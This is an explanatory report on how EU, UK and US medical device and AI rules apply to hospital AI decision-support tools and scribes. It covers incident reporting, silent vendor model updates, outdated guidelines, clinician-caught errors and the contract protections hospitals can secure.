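The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life, and to report serious incidents and significant increases in less serious ones. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and it is stricter than Britain's rules about some software. A program that suggests treatments without giving a diagnosis may be a self-declared Class I device in Britain, but it would normally need certification by an outside body in Northern Ireland.

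The AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such certification. The manufacturer must have a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Hospitals must monitor the system in use, tell the manufacturer about risks, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties are not yet in force in December 2026. They were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and the EU has since moved to postpone them to August 2028. Once they apply, reports of harm to patients will still go through the device rules, because the Act limits its own incident reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

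One part of the AI Act already affects the models behind medical products. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The reporting rules for products that are devices differ in who must report and how quickly:

| Where | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Incidents that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat |
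| US | Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to do so if they happen again | Usually 30 days |
| US | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |

### A vendor's silent update

A hospital's decision-support tool may run on a rented model that the provider changes without announcing it. If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including the rented model, and must assess whether the change affects safety, which it can't do without knowing about the change. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on those models. This may help the manufacturer, but it doesn't give the hospital a right to be notified.

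If the tool is not a device, the hospital itself will probably have to detect the change, for example by rerunning its regression tests. In either case, an incident report is required only if the new version has caused serious harm or shown a fault that could cause it.

### A guideline that changes while the product does not

A guideline body may lower the dose of a drug because the old dose was dangerous, while a decision-support tool keeps recommending the old one. Nobody has changed the product, so rules on product changes don't apply. The guideline body also has no general duty to tell software companies about its new edition.

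In the EU, a device manufacturer should still notice the problem, because its surveillance has to include the relevant medical literature. It is less clear when the manufacturer must report it. Under US rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its specifications, which include the claims on its label, or to perform as intended. A tool labeled as providing current guidance has malfunctioned if it gives the old dose. If it is labeled as covering only the 2022 edition, the manufacturer could argue that it works as specified. The manufacturer would still have to report a death or serious injury that the tool may have contributed to.

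If a tool is exempt from medical device regulation, the hospital or the doctor has to notice its errors. The US exemption requires that doctors be able to check the basis for a recommendation, but the tool may cite a real guideline that is out of date.

A guideline change matters much less for a scribe that only records what people say.

### An error that a clinician catches

Suppose an AI scribe writes hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine, and the doctor corrects the draft before signing it. If the scribe is not classed as a medical device, its supplier has no duty to report the error to a device regulator. In England, the doctor can record it in the hospital's incident system, which feeds a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Doctors are unlikely to do this often, because filling in the form takes much longer than correcting the word.

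If the scribe is a device, the manufacturer may have to report the error even though nobody was harmed. European and British rules cover events that might have led to serious harm, and US rules cover malfunctions that would be likely to cause it if they happened again. The manufacturer could argue that a doctor's review is part of how the product works and that this safeguard succeeded. This argument is weaker if doctors often miss the same error.

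The manufacturer also has to learn of an error before it can report it. A US hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, and an edit that corrects an error in a draft may look like a change of style.

### What contracts can add

A contract can give a hospital rights that device law does not. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent on the day of the MHRA's guidance, NHS England told NHS leaders to secure rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes throughout the contract, including when the AI model is updated. The earlier guidance on scribes is less useful here because the contract terms it lists cover training, maintenance, response times and availability, such as 99.9% uptime, which a scribe could achieve while still writing the wrong drug.

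The contract can deal with silent updates by requiring the vendor to give advance notice of any change to the model, system prompt, retrieval index or safety filters. The notice period should be long enough for the hospital to run its tests. The contract can also require version pinning, but the vendor can promise this only if its own contract with the model provider allows it. Urgent security repairs may need an exception, with notice afterwards.

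To handle guideline changes, the contract can name the guidelines the tool follows, set a deadline for adopting new editions, and make the vendor responsible for removing old documents from the index. These terms establish in advance who is responsible for noticing a change, such as a new dose.

For errors that clinicians catch, the hospital needs access to logs of the input, draft, signed version, retrieved documents and model version. With an AI scribe, the hospital may also need the recording for a limited time, subject to privacy law. The contract can require the vendor to tell the hospital about similar errors elsewhere, which partly makes up for the lack of a reporting duty for products that are not medical devices.

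Even a good contract may not transfer the hospital's liability to the supplier. NHS England warns that a hospital can remain responsible to the patient if the supplier has too little insurance or does not accept full responsibility. Being on the NHS supplier list does not guarantee that a supplier has completed the requirements, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks.

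Contracts also work best for hospitals with enough staff to use them. In an earlier investigation of electronic prescribing software, which was not about AI, HSSIB found that many hospital trusts lacked the resources, skills or support to manage the safety risks they were responsible for. Trusts often shared what they learned about those risks only through informal networks. A hospital that finds a scribe's error in its own logs may get it fixed without other hospitals hearing about it.
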